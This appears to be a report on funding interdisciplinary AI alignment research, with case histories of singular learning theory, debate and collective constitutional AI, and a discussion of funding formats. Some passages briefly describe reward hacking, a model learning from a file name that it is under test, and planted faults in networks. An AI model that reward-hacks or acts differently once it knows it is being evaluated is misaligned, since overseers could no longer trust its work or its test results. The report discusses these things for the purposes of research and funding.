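The machine-learning researcher and the psychologist would probably first disagree about what it means to judge an AI's answers well. The machine-learning researcher would propose counting how often people end up with the right answer. The psychologist would object that if the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, someone who believes everything it writes will score 80 per cent. Someone who accepts 80 per cent of its correct answers and rejects 60 per cent of its incorrect ones will score only 76 per cent, even though only this second person can tell correct answers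 from incorrect ones.

The philosopher instead objects that people can reach the right answer by accepting a terrible argument. If they do this often, they may be easy to mislead on harder questions where they can rely only on the arguments.

Structured dialogue suits this disagreement. Each of them could rate the statement "a person who reaches the right answer has judged the argument well" from 1 to 5 before anyone designs anything. The machine-learning researcher might give it a 5 and the philosopher a 1. An hour of discussion could then lead to a better design, with four kinds of item:

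| | Good argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | People should accept both | People should accept the answer only if they have other grounds |
| Incorrect answer | Misleading evidence could fool a careful reader | People should reject both |

The philosopher will point out that in logic a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The team therefore has to define a good argument in its glossary as one supported by the evidence shown to the reader. The design now depends on all three fields, because the machine-learning researcher has to get a model to argue convincingly for false answers, the psychologist has to separate good judgement from a general willingness to agree, and the philosopher has to define what the readers are judging.

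The team will probably argue next about how much evidence is enough. The machine-learning researcher would rather test 50 people on each of several models, because a result about one model may soon be out of date. The psychologist calculates that if each person answers one question, the study needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

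A written plan helps more here than further discussion of principles. Before collecting data, the team should decide how many participants to include, what the main comparison is, and what result would count against its hypothesis. It could test one model thoroughly and run a smaller check on a second. The philosopher may still doubt that a study of today's models tells us much about systems far more capable than their judges. No sample size will resolve that doubt, so the plan should state which systems the conclusion covers.

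The team's agreement needs a separate clause on credit. The machine-learning researcher wants a conference paper within six months, the psychologist needs a journal article, and the philosopher's department may value single-author work. Writing three separate papers would satisfy everyone but could undo the integration the team has achieved. The team could agree to write the joint paper first, settle the author order before seeing the results, and let each member use the data afterwards for a paper in their own field.

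The last problem, which researchers who study teams call disciplinary capture, is easier to miss. The machine-learning researcher runs the models and may also hold the grant, so small decisions will tend to favor that researcher's priorities. For example, if false but well-argued answers prove difficult to generate, the quickest fix is to drop them, which would remove the cases the philosopher cares about most. A 20-minute debrief after a pilot with 20 people would give the team a chance to notice such decisions, especially if the philosopher speaks first.

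Two days together to design the study and one to discuss the pilot results would probably be enough, with video calls in between. The funder can't change what the psychologist's department counts towards promotion, but it could pay for three extra months so that the psychologist has time to write the journal article as well.

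## How did alignment's existing cross-disciplinary results come about?

Backward tracing starts with a result and follows the papers, job changes, meetings and grants that led to it, whereas evaluators usually start with a programme and look for its results. An evaluator can use tracing to find influences that no programme would report, such as a mathematician's private reading, but will miss the people who tried something similar without success.

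By 2026, people outside the original groups were testing, using or arguing about work from four combinations of fields. These were singular learning theory, debate, social choice theory and public input into a model's principles. This section includes them because of their results, regardless of the format that produced them. It also includes factored cognition, an idea from the same period that led to little further work, as a contrast.

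### Singular learning theory

Much of standard statistics applies only to models whose predictions change whenever their parameters change, but a neural network's parameters can always be adjusted in ways that don't affect its output. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, spent about two decades using algebraic geometry to work out how such models learn.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the data pin a solution down. Suppose a model has ten parameters and its error rises like a sum of ten squares around the best setting. Then λ is 10/2, or 5. If two of the ten parameters make no difference, λ is 8/2, or 4. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that more settings of the parameters produce it. With *n* training examples, an ideal learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly

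n × average error + λ × log n

If a solution with a λ of 5 has an average error 0.01 lower than one with a λ of 4, the simpler solution is favored up to about 650 examples and the more accurate one after that. Learning should therefore happen in stages. An engineer who could detect the stages might notice a network acquiring a new ability or fault during training.

Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet recalls opening Watanabe's book on singular learning theory, deciding that it couldn't be right and putting it away. Murfet later came back to it and was studying the theory seriously by about 2020. Alexander Oldenziel, who had a background in mathematics, then emailed to ask what the theory could offer alignment. Murfet ignored the first email and, when Oldenziel persisted,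 replied that the theory probably wasn't useful. Murfet changed position after reading more about alignment, and there was a rough research plan by mid-2023.

*Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a two-week summit in Berkeley that June, with a week of lectures and a week of research talks. The summit spread singular learning theory but didn't persuade everyone who came. *My hopes for alignment* is by an attendee who became enthusiastic only later, when two researchers found that some of the theory's predictions held in a small network trained to do arithmetic.

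Timaeus launched in October 2023 with a core team of four and $142,000 raised through Manifund, a website for funding projects. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had a physics degree and had been a MATS fellow, so one of the founders came through a fellowship, though the idea did not. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 in January 2025, and Murfet left the university at about that time. A share of the original $142,000 would have been too little to justify giving up a tenured post. Timaeus's founders have since helped to start Resolution.

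Timaeus and its collaborators found that small language models learn in stages, some of which are hard to see in the ordinary error curve. They then extended their measurements to models with billions of parameters, and said this had removed their main doubts about whether the methods were practical.

An outside test suggests they were a little too confident. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how a model with a billion parameters learned to match brackets. They interfered with its 144 components to find which ones did the matching, then checked whether a component's parameters became more tightly constrained when the component began to matter more. The two changes were moderately correlated, at 0.51, but largely because both followed a trend across the whole model. That figure also relies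 on the Fisher information, a much older measure of curvature, rather than on λ. The usual settings for estimating λ at this scale moved the parameters so far that the model's predictions changed.

Even so, three computer scientists in Los Angeles could take up the theory, test it and find its weak points, which counts as progress. The theory has not yet made the largest models safer. Resolution, which has an incentive to promote the work, accepts that no theoretical alignment non-profit has so far affected how deep learning works at that scale.

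### Debate

Debate began at OpenAI in 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge. They drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, and in particular on proofs in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The judge asks each of them for the totals of the first and second halves, and checks that these add up to the sum that debater claimed. The debaters must then disagree about at least one half, so the judge repeats this with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to settle the dispute.

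Debate works only if the judge gets the easy steps right, and people have biases. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, guessed that debate would help good judges and make bad ones worse. They wanted social scientists to test this with people in place of the AI debaters, because the language models of the time couldn't sustain a realistic argument. In a post with the same title, OpenAI (2019) announced plans to hire social scientists full time. Several of its researchers had already helped organise a workshop on the subject at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences.

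It is hard to tell how many social scientists the call brought in. Irving's own moves to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute may have mattered more, because researchers at both later published work on debate.

The experiments took years to produce a clear gain. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates failed to help judges in 2022. In 2023, when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. People wrote those debates, much as Irving and Askell had suggested. Later studies found that debate without a hidden text had no consistent advantage over letting judges answer on their own.

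Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with 507 people and a team that included computer scientists and neuroscientists. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two AI systems and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The initial accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, partly because the design called for about half the judges to hold a relevant false belief. Consultancy didn't help. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy was still not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own significance test doesn't support this (p = 1.0).

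AI judges did less well. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85 per cent accuracy. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points and Claude's fell by 6.3, although the fall could be chance. The guess about a threshold of ability doesn't explain why two judges with the same starting accuracy would move in opposite directions.

Developers may want to use AI judges anyway, because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply almost restored accuracy. This is the closest debate has come to practical use, eight years after the first paper. It also removes the human judge from the process that Irving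 and Askell wanted social scientists to study.

### Social choice theory

A standard training method contains Borda's voting rule, and the mathematics behind this finding existed long before anyone had a reason to apply it to chatbots. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. Other researchers stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023.

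The best-known attempt to bring social choice theory and AI alignment together was a three-day workshop at Berkeley in December 2023. Its organisers were Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, and Jobst Heitzig of a climate research institute in Potsdam. The website of *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023* lists 27 participants, including voting theorists and people who train language models. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley AI Alignment Workshop*, the funder gave $26,000 for the workshop and for Heitzig to attend three conferences. Other sponsors also contributed.

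*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) appeared about four months later. It set out the questions that voting theorists could help with, such as whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Nine of its 12 authors had been at the workshop.

In one of their examples, people rate an AI's answers from 0 to 10. Two raters give an answer 6, and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the developer averages the ratings, the third rater gets a result of 5 by answering honestly but can pull it down to 4 by giving a 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating. A voting theorist would recognize this incentive immediately, but an engineer who had always treated disagreement as random error might never look for it.

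The workshop clearly led to the paper, since Conitzer and colleagues say so in their acknowledgements. Its role in starting the field is much less clear. Siththaranjan and colleagues' work also dates from 2023, so a workshop held that December can hardly have prompted it. Two other groups published papers on social choice and alignment in the spring of 2024, and nobody from either group is on the list of participants. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites one of those papers alongside Conitzer and colleagues' when it introduces the idea. The fields were also already close, because many voting theorists worked in computer science and had held their own regular workshop since 2006. The Berkeley meeting probably brought the connection forward by a few months and made it easier to notice, which is still good value for $26,000.

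Ordinary research grants have since become the main support for this work. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for instance, acknowledges funding from the US National Science Foundation, the US Navy's research office and two smaller funders. The workshop's organisers scheduled another in Paris for February 2026, according to *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2026 Europe*.

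Researchers have also developed alternatives to Borda's rule. In one, called Nash learning, developers train the model directly on people's preferences between answers instead of giving each answer a single score. The ideal result matches a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. In the earlier example with 100 raters, that rule would choose A, the answer that a majority ranked first. Companies seldom explain how they combine their raters' choices, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this research has changed any products.

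### Public input into a model's principles

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its own staff originally put together. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, was testing ways for the public to influence AI. In 2023, CIP set up what it called Alignment Assemblies, and it saw Anthropic's method as a way to turn the assemblies' conclusions into a model's behaviour. The two organisations tested this with their own staff, none of whom had to change fields, and announced the experiment the same year.

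For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, who suggested 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online tool for group discussion. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. Each principle's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second.

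Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. If 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.45 and ranks below a statement that 70 per cent of each group supports, which scores 0.49. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent agreement in each.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The first model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and performed about as well as the second on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles, which would have been the most useful result.

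"Collective Constitutional AI" openly describes the many choices the researchers made on the public's behalf. They accepted only people who had already heard of generative AI, reduced the suggestions to 275, and kept the same number of ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, so a developer repeating the exercise now would have to let people vote on that statement.

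The research seems to have had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. According to the company's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, it led to one additional principle, on respect for disability rights. Its larger contribution is a complete procedure, with data and code that anyone can reuse. It also gave theorists a concrete example to criticise.

### Factored cognition, which led little further

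Irving and Askell mention Factored Cognition, an earlier project at the non-profit Ought that mixed AI safety with social science. Its researchers hoped people could supervise an AI's work on a hard problem by splitting the problem into small questions, each of which someone could answer without seeing the rest. They tested this on people. In one exercise, programmers each spent ten minutes on a problem and then handed it to a stranger.

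The experiments were slow and never clearly showed which hard problems can be split up in this way. Ought stopped experimenting on people and turned to building Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers, which became a separate company in 2023. Elicit kept part of the original idea, as it breaks a research question into steps.

Ought had much of what the successful cases had, including capable researchers, philanthropic money and a precise idea. Debate may have fared better because its human judges were part of the system researchers hoped to build, which kept experiments on judges useful as AI improved. Ought's participants stood in for AI systems, so there was less reason to pay them once language models could do small tasks themselves. A funder in 2018 could have seen this difference but could not have known how soon it would matter.

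### What started the work

| Case | First step | Early money | Time to a first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | A mathematician's reading, then an email | $142,000 through Manifund | About three years |
| Debate | Researchers at a company | OpenAI's own budget | Five years to a clear gain for human judges |
| Social choice | Several groups at about the same time | University posts, and $26,000 for a workshop | Four months from workshop to joint paper |
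| Public input | A partnership between a non-profit and a company | Staff time at both | Under a year |
| Factored cognition | A new non-profit | Philanthropic grants | No clear answer |

None of the five results began with an open call, a sandpit, a prize or a fellowship. One depended on a person who retrained, and two on a company that already employed people with the needed expertise. Meetings helped with singular learning theory, debate and social choice, but only after someone had seen the connection. The work on singular learning theory and the work on social choice each also received a small grant after the main idea was in place.

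Formal programmes have had little time to show results, so it is too early to conclude that they don't matter. PIBBSS took its first fellows in 2022, and the Alignment Project opened in 2025. An idea that needs three to five years to mature could hardly have come through either programme and become well known by now.

The missing failures are a more serious problem, because backward tracing finds the successes but not how many people tried each route. Suppose 2,000 researchers look into alignment on their own and four produce something important, while a programme funds 100 people and one does. People working on their own then produce four of the five important results, but the programme's success rate is five times as high (1 per cent against 0.2 per cent).

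The histories also depend on memory. Grant records and workshop websites confirm the dates, but the account of why Murfet took alignment seriously comes from a 2024 interview, after the work had begun to succeed. People are more likely to remember an email that changed their career than one that didn't. There are also only five cases, so replacing one could noticeably change the pattern.

The cases are better evidence about what a connection between fields requires. In each of the four successes, someone knew enough about both sides to ask a specific question, such as which voting rule a reward model applies. For singular learning theory, Oldenziel needed enough mathematics to see that Watanabe's work might matter and the persistence to write twice, but not a grant. If Oldenziel kept a list of the other mathematicians who got such an email and never took up alignment, it would supply some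 of the failed attempts missing from these cases.

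## Which formats suit technical, social and conceptual problems?

Knowing whether a specific question is technical, social or conceptual doesn't help a funder much in deciding how to pay for an answer. Estimating a network's average output and building a library of trained networks are both technical tasks, but a contest suits the first and would be a poor way to do the second. Conceptual work can also win prizes, as Thornley's work on shutdown did.

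Five properties of a problem are a better guide to choosing a format than whether it is technical, social or conceptual: how easily people can check success, whether the work can be divided, whether it needs the most advanced AI models, how much it depends on unwritten know-how, and whether researchers agree on the question. In the table, E means some evidence supports the advice, and R means the advice is based on reasoning alone.

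| If... | Prize | Sandpit | Fellowship | Open call | FRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success is cheap to check | Good fit (E) | No difference (R) | No difference (R) | Less need for one (R) | Good fit (R) |
| The parts have to fit together | Poor fit (R) | Good for a small new team (E) | Poor fit (R) | Good for an existing team (E) | Good for a large team (R) |
| The work needs the most advanced models | Poor fit (R) | No difference (R) | Good inside an AI company (R) | Only if access comes with the grant (R) | Only with strong security (R) |
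| The work needs a lot of unwritten know-how | Poor fit (R) | Helps a little (R) | Good fit (E) | Favours insiders (R) | Good if it can hire experts (R) |
| The question is unsettled | Only for ideas and counterexamples (E) | Good fit (R) | Good fit (R) | Small grants only (E) | Poor fit (R) |

Only six of the table's 25 entries have any supporting evidence, and none of that evidence compares two formats on the same problem. Funders should therefore treat the entries as first guesses.

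Prizes depend more than other formats on judges being able to check the results. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success and agree on it, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic mistakes on others, such as judging how much we can learn about a powerful model from a test on a small one. A prize for such a task would reward the entry that best exploits the judges' mistakes. Open calls and fellowships are probably safer here, because they pay before anyone has to judge the answer (R).

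A prize suits problems that many people can attempt separately, each taking on the whole problem. The software contests described earlier support this for problems that need several kinds of knowledge (E). When each person does one part instead, the parts have to fit together. A sandpit can assemble three or four people for that, but twenty engineers probably need a common employer. If one person has to understand the whole problem, as in some philosophy, a fellowship is the natural choice (R).

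Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use long after companies develop them. A company may even be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets access. These restrictions would shut out most prize entrants. Funders should still ask whether a project needs such a model, because researchers found many of the limits of the insecure-code result by testing open models. If the project doesn't need one, any of the five formats could work (R).

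A funder can reduce the know-how outsiders need to bring by having some of it written down. InnoCentive's staff did this for their companies' problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* does something similar for the Alignment Project, listing questions for particular disciplines so that newcomers can go straight to their own field. When a problem needs little know-how beyond what is on the page, prizes and open calls become much more accessible to outsiders (E for prizes, R for calls).

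If researchers don't yet agree on the question, a focused research organization (FRO) may spend five years building the wrong thing. The most suitable format can change during a project, since researchers may settle the question at a workshop, or a new dataset may make success easy to check. It's therefore usually best to use several formats in sequence, with a chance to stop after each.

### Three recommendations

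The budgets below are rough estimates for illustration.

| | Library of training runs | Procedure for conflicting preferences | Definition of a system's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three-day workshop, $100,000 | Four-day sandpit with three awards, $1.05 million | Two-year fellowships for four pairs, $2 million |
| Next | Grant for a six-month pilot, $1 million | Grant for a randomised trial, $800,000 | Prize for counterexamples, $100,000 |
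| Last | Five-year FRO, $30 million, then a $500,000 prize | Prize for ways to rig the procedure, $100,000 | Grant for a prediction test, $200,000 |
| Total | $31.6 million | $1.95 million | $2.3 million |
| Stop if | Fewer than two of five outside groups get a useful result from the pilot | The procedures give nearly the same answers | No definition improves predictions |

The technical example is the library of networks with known faults from the section on FROs. It can start with small open models. Learning theorists want it to include many snapshots of each network during training, while security researchers want faults that are hard to find. A workshop can settle what to include. The pilot then has to show that the faults appear reliably, which isn't certain, since the insecure-code effect was inconsistent across open models.

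Fifteen staff at $250,000 a year would cost $18.75 million over five years, leaving about $11 million for computing, storage and security. The funder should reconsider its support after 18 months, with less than a third of the money spent, and close the FRO if no outside group has used the first networks in its own research. A prize would make no sense at the start but would become possible if the library succeeds. Because the FRO knows which networks have faults, it can hold back 50 networks and automatically score methods for finding the faulty ones among them.

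One risk is that a convenient library of planted faults could draw people away from faults that arise on their own. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI likewise tend to concentrate on areas with plenty of data. The FRO could reserve a tenth of its networks for faults that outsiders propose.

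In the social example, voting theorists can prove whether a rule resists near-copies, but the fairness of a procedure can't be proved. The few people needed for this work probably haven't met, so a sandpit is a sensible start. It could bring together a total of 24 voting theorists, survey researchers, engineers and political theorists for $150,000, then fund three teams at $300,000 each.

The best team would then run a trial that randomly assigns 3,000 people to one of three procedures: a simple majority vote, the rule from *Collective Constitutional AI* that multiplies two groups' rates of agreement, or a developer's own choice. The team would train a small model on each result and show participants its answers to contested questions. It would then ask those whose view had lost whether they would accept the same procedure again. With 400 of these participants under each procedure, the trial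 would have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in acceptance between procedures.

People may accept a procedure only because they haven't noticed its flaws. The final prize would therefore go to whoever shows how 5 per cent of participants could change the most outcomes. A judge can check this by recounting the votes. Before paying for the trial, the funder should find at least one developer willing to consider the winning procedure. If the procedures agree on more than 95 per cent of contested questions, the funder should stop after the trial, because developers may as well use the cheapest one.

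The conceptual example requires a long collaboration more than a large budget. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a non-profit that wants to define AI safety as precisely as cryptographers define security. In cryptography, definitions and working systems develop together. A new protocol may reveal the right concept, and a proof that something is impossible may show that the problem needs restating. A philosopher trying to define a system's goals should therefore work with someone who builds and tests systems for long enough to revise the definition several times.

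Funding eight people, in four pairs, at $125,000 each a year for two years would cost $2 million. The pairs should work separately at first, so that one early idea doesn't take over. After a year, each pair would publish a definition and a list of cases it must get right, and the funder would end the fellowship of any pair that couldn't. Outsiders could then win $5,000 for a case in which a definition leads to an answer its pair had ruled out, such as that a mouse wandering at random has a goal. Judging would be fairly easy because each pair would have committed to its answers in advance.

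The last step is to test whether the definitions of "goal" are useful. Researchers would watch an AI agent in half of a set of situations, use each definition to infer its goals, and predict what it does in the other half. They would compare these predictions with those of a statistical model that doesn't use goals. A definition could pass this test without capturing everything philosophers mean by "goal", but one that never improves a prediction is little use for safety.

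### When AI systems do much of the research

By late 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems and running experiments. An economist can ask one to explain how a reward model works and write code to test it. This makes it easier to enter another field, which is partly what sandpits and fellowships are for.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in or near biomedicine. The average number of fields in which they published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 per cent above the earlier trend. Among scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI use, the mix of fields in their papers depended less on their collaborators' fields. They may be getting from AI some of what they once needed colleagues for. But these scientists already worked across more fields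 before 2022, and the study can't show that AI caused the change. Collaboration across fields also became more common, so AI has not replaced colleagues from other disciplines overall.

Sandpits can probably spend less time on the basics of each field and more on choosing a question. An FRO may need fewer engineers, so before anyone hires 15 people, the pilot for the model library should measure how much of the work AI agents can do.

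Open calls have a harder problem, because reviewers can now learn less about applicants from a well-written proposal. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals from two large American universities. High rather than low AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the National Institutes of Health, but with no clear difference at the National Science Foundation. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals also tend to differ less from earlier research. Reviewers would learn more from a short paid trial, like the one in the X-Labs programme, than from polished prose.

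Fellowships should put more weight on judgement, such as knowing which surprising result is probably a bug. People usually learn this as junior members of a team, and there may be fewer of these positions. Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior scientists on papers that used AI and 2.89 on other papers. This is a correlation, and the data mostly predate large language models, but it is a reason to protect junior posts with mentors.

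### Can theory filter automated research?

Resolution argues that theory makes it possible to automate more research safely. Agents can produce hundreds of apparent advances. Experiments will expose some of the false ones, and a theory that predicts what should happen can expose more. Resolution writes in its launch post that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof will need testing.

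Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are correct. An experimental check passes 90 per cent of the correct results and 10 per cent of the false ones, leaving 45 correct and 95 false, so only 32 per cent of the remaining results are correct. Applying an equally accurate theoretical check that makes unrelated mistakes would then leave about 40 correct and 10 false, raising the share to 81 per cent.

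Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think the mistakes may be related. Copies of one model share the same training, and human reviewers share biases. Ten papers might suggest that a system is safe while depending on the same mistaken account of how such systems behave. In the example, if half of the 95 false results rest on an assumption that the theory also makes, that half will pass the second check too, and the share of correct results will be only 44 per cent.

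They also expect errors in automated research to be harder to find than human errors. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Physicists can usually correct errors by trying again, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

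The two sides overlap, since Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote the paper and helped found Resolution, whose launch post cites it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much independent checking theory can supply, which nobody has measured for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting by giving agents and non-experts research problems that humans solved after the agents' training data ended. A funder could pay for this through a small open call and include people from fields with their own ways of catching errors, such as auditing or experimental psychology.

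Bowkis and colleagues count choosing which research directions to fund among the tasks that are hard to check. Funders should be slow to hand this choice to AI systems, even ones that review individual proposals well.

### Does AI narrow what people study?

If AI makes everyone's ideas more alike, combining more fields won't produce as many new approaches. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers and compared the roughly 311,000 that used AI with the others. The AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and there was 22 per cent less engagement between papers that followed up the same work. But most of the AI was older machine learning, so the results may not apply to today's systems.

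*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for an abrupt change after 2022 in 2.5 million papers. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics and fell in computer science, where the decline had begun years earlier. In biomedicine it seemed to drop sharply, but much of the drop came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles, which made papers look more alike. Zheng and colleagues even found publications spreading more evenly across topics in major fields.

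The evidence is more worrying for ideas that AI agents generate themselves. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents small sets of recent papers and collected 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers in the same areas, even though the agents were told to produce novel ones. They were also closer to the starting papers than later human work was. Four of the five models were fairly small, but GPT-5.4 had a larger gap of about 11 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

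Using several companies' models may not help much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.64 between different providers' answers on materials science, compared with 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. Restarting an agent looks more useful on some tasks. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of one agent from the same starting point levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.

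Published science has not clearly narrowed since 2022, but a funder who let AI agents propose the questions would probably get a narrower set. Judges could easily miss this because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each look new and still follow a handful of templates. Funders should therefore compare proposals with one another as well as scoring each one. At a sandpit, participants could write down their own questions before anyone consults a model.

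### A few large organisations or many small bets?

Supporters of concentration argue that large organisations can share equipment, attract talent and take on projects too big for a small team. Resolution also cites security and the engineering needed for automated research. Supporters of dispersal reply that nobody can reliably pick the best projects in advance, so a funder should back many.

Past research mostly favours many smaller grants over a few large ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of grant size and scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants had no clear benefit, did worse, or brought diminishing returns above some level. That level varied widely. At one American medical institute, output per laboratory grew little beyond about $300,000 and fell beyond $750,000, while at another, returns began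 to diminish only at about $4.5 million. Very small grants also did poorly.

These studies mostly counted papers and citations, which would miss the value of a shared tool like Lean. Many also concerned North American biomedicine. Their findings may not hold if research is automated. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) argues that scientific output depends more on the number of researchers than on the amount of money. If agents can do the research, money can buy more of it without more people, and the returns on a large grant might take longer to diminish. But if people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, their time will soon limit output again. Whether large alignment organisations are worth funding depends heavily on which of these is true.

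Funding can be too concentrated as well. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that one dominant funder's blind spots become the whole field's blind spots, and recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think. Lewars runs a service that advises donors and acknowledges this conflict of interest. The concern is still reasonable for alignment, where Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder and also pays for Resolution.

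Having more funders makes a harmful project more likely to be funded, because only one of them has to say yes. If five independent funders each have a 10 per cent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. More funders also improve the chances of a good but unusual project. Lewars suggests having a handful of large funders who compare notes, which seems sensible if they discuss possible harms but don't try to agree on which ideas are promising. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, though, and new funders may hire them away from existing ones.

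The best compromise is to concentrate money on resources that many groups can share, such as secure computing or the model library, and to let many people choose the research questions. With $50 million, a funder could pay for all three projects above and have about $14 million left for more than 50 grants of $250,000, chosen by two or three panels that don't consult one another. If the library's pilot failed, the $30 million set aside for the FRO could pay for another 120 grants.

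## How can a funder tell whether a format worked?

The spending plans in the previous section are mostly first guesses, so a funder who follows them needs to check whether they worked. The quickest measures use reference lists, proposals and citations, which a computer can process by the thousand. Better measures require people to read the research. To estimate what the money changed, the funder also needs a comparison group, which is much easier to set up before awarding any grants.

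### How mixed is a piece of work?

The best-known measure, the Rao-Stirling index, starts from a paper's reference list:

index = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, for every i and j that differ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Leahey and colleagues score scientists' articles with the same formula, written with similarity instead of distance.

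Suppose a paper has ten references: five in machine learning, three in economics and two in philosophy. The sum includes each pair of fields twice, once in each order.

| Pair | Distance | Product of shares | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and economics | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Machine learning and philosophy | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Economics and philosophy | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
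| Index | | | 0.40 |

The result depends a lot on how a database classifies the references. If it files the two philosophy papers under cognitive science, which has a distance of 0.3 from machine learning and 0.5 from economics, the index falls to 0.30.

A bigger problem is that a paper can cite economists and philosophers in its first paragraph, never use their ideas and still score 0.40. The work on Borda's rule could score low despite combining two fields, because many voting theorists publish in computer science. Digital Science, a research-analytics company, concluded in a report that no indicator of interdisciplinarity is enough alone, and that funders should use them only to check consistency.

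The evaluators of UKRI's pilot couldn't use reference lists because the projects had hardly begun. Davé, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain their alternative in the technical annexes, *Evaluation of the Cross-Research Council Responsive Mode (CRCRM) Pilot Scheme*. They took each project's title and summary, found the 50 most similar earlier publications among more than 200 million, and recorded the fields of those publications. From these they calculated the concentration index described in the section on open calls, and entropy:

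H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

An even split between four fields gives an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. The pilot's awards averaged 1.46 in the first round and 1.51 in the second, equivalent to even splits between about 4.3 and 4.5 fields. UKRI's ordinary cross-council projects averaged 1.14, equivalent to about 3.1 fields. The pilot's awards also looked more mixed when the evaluators compared each one with the ten most similar projects from other schemes. But entropy, like the concentration index, can't show whether a project combines its fields.

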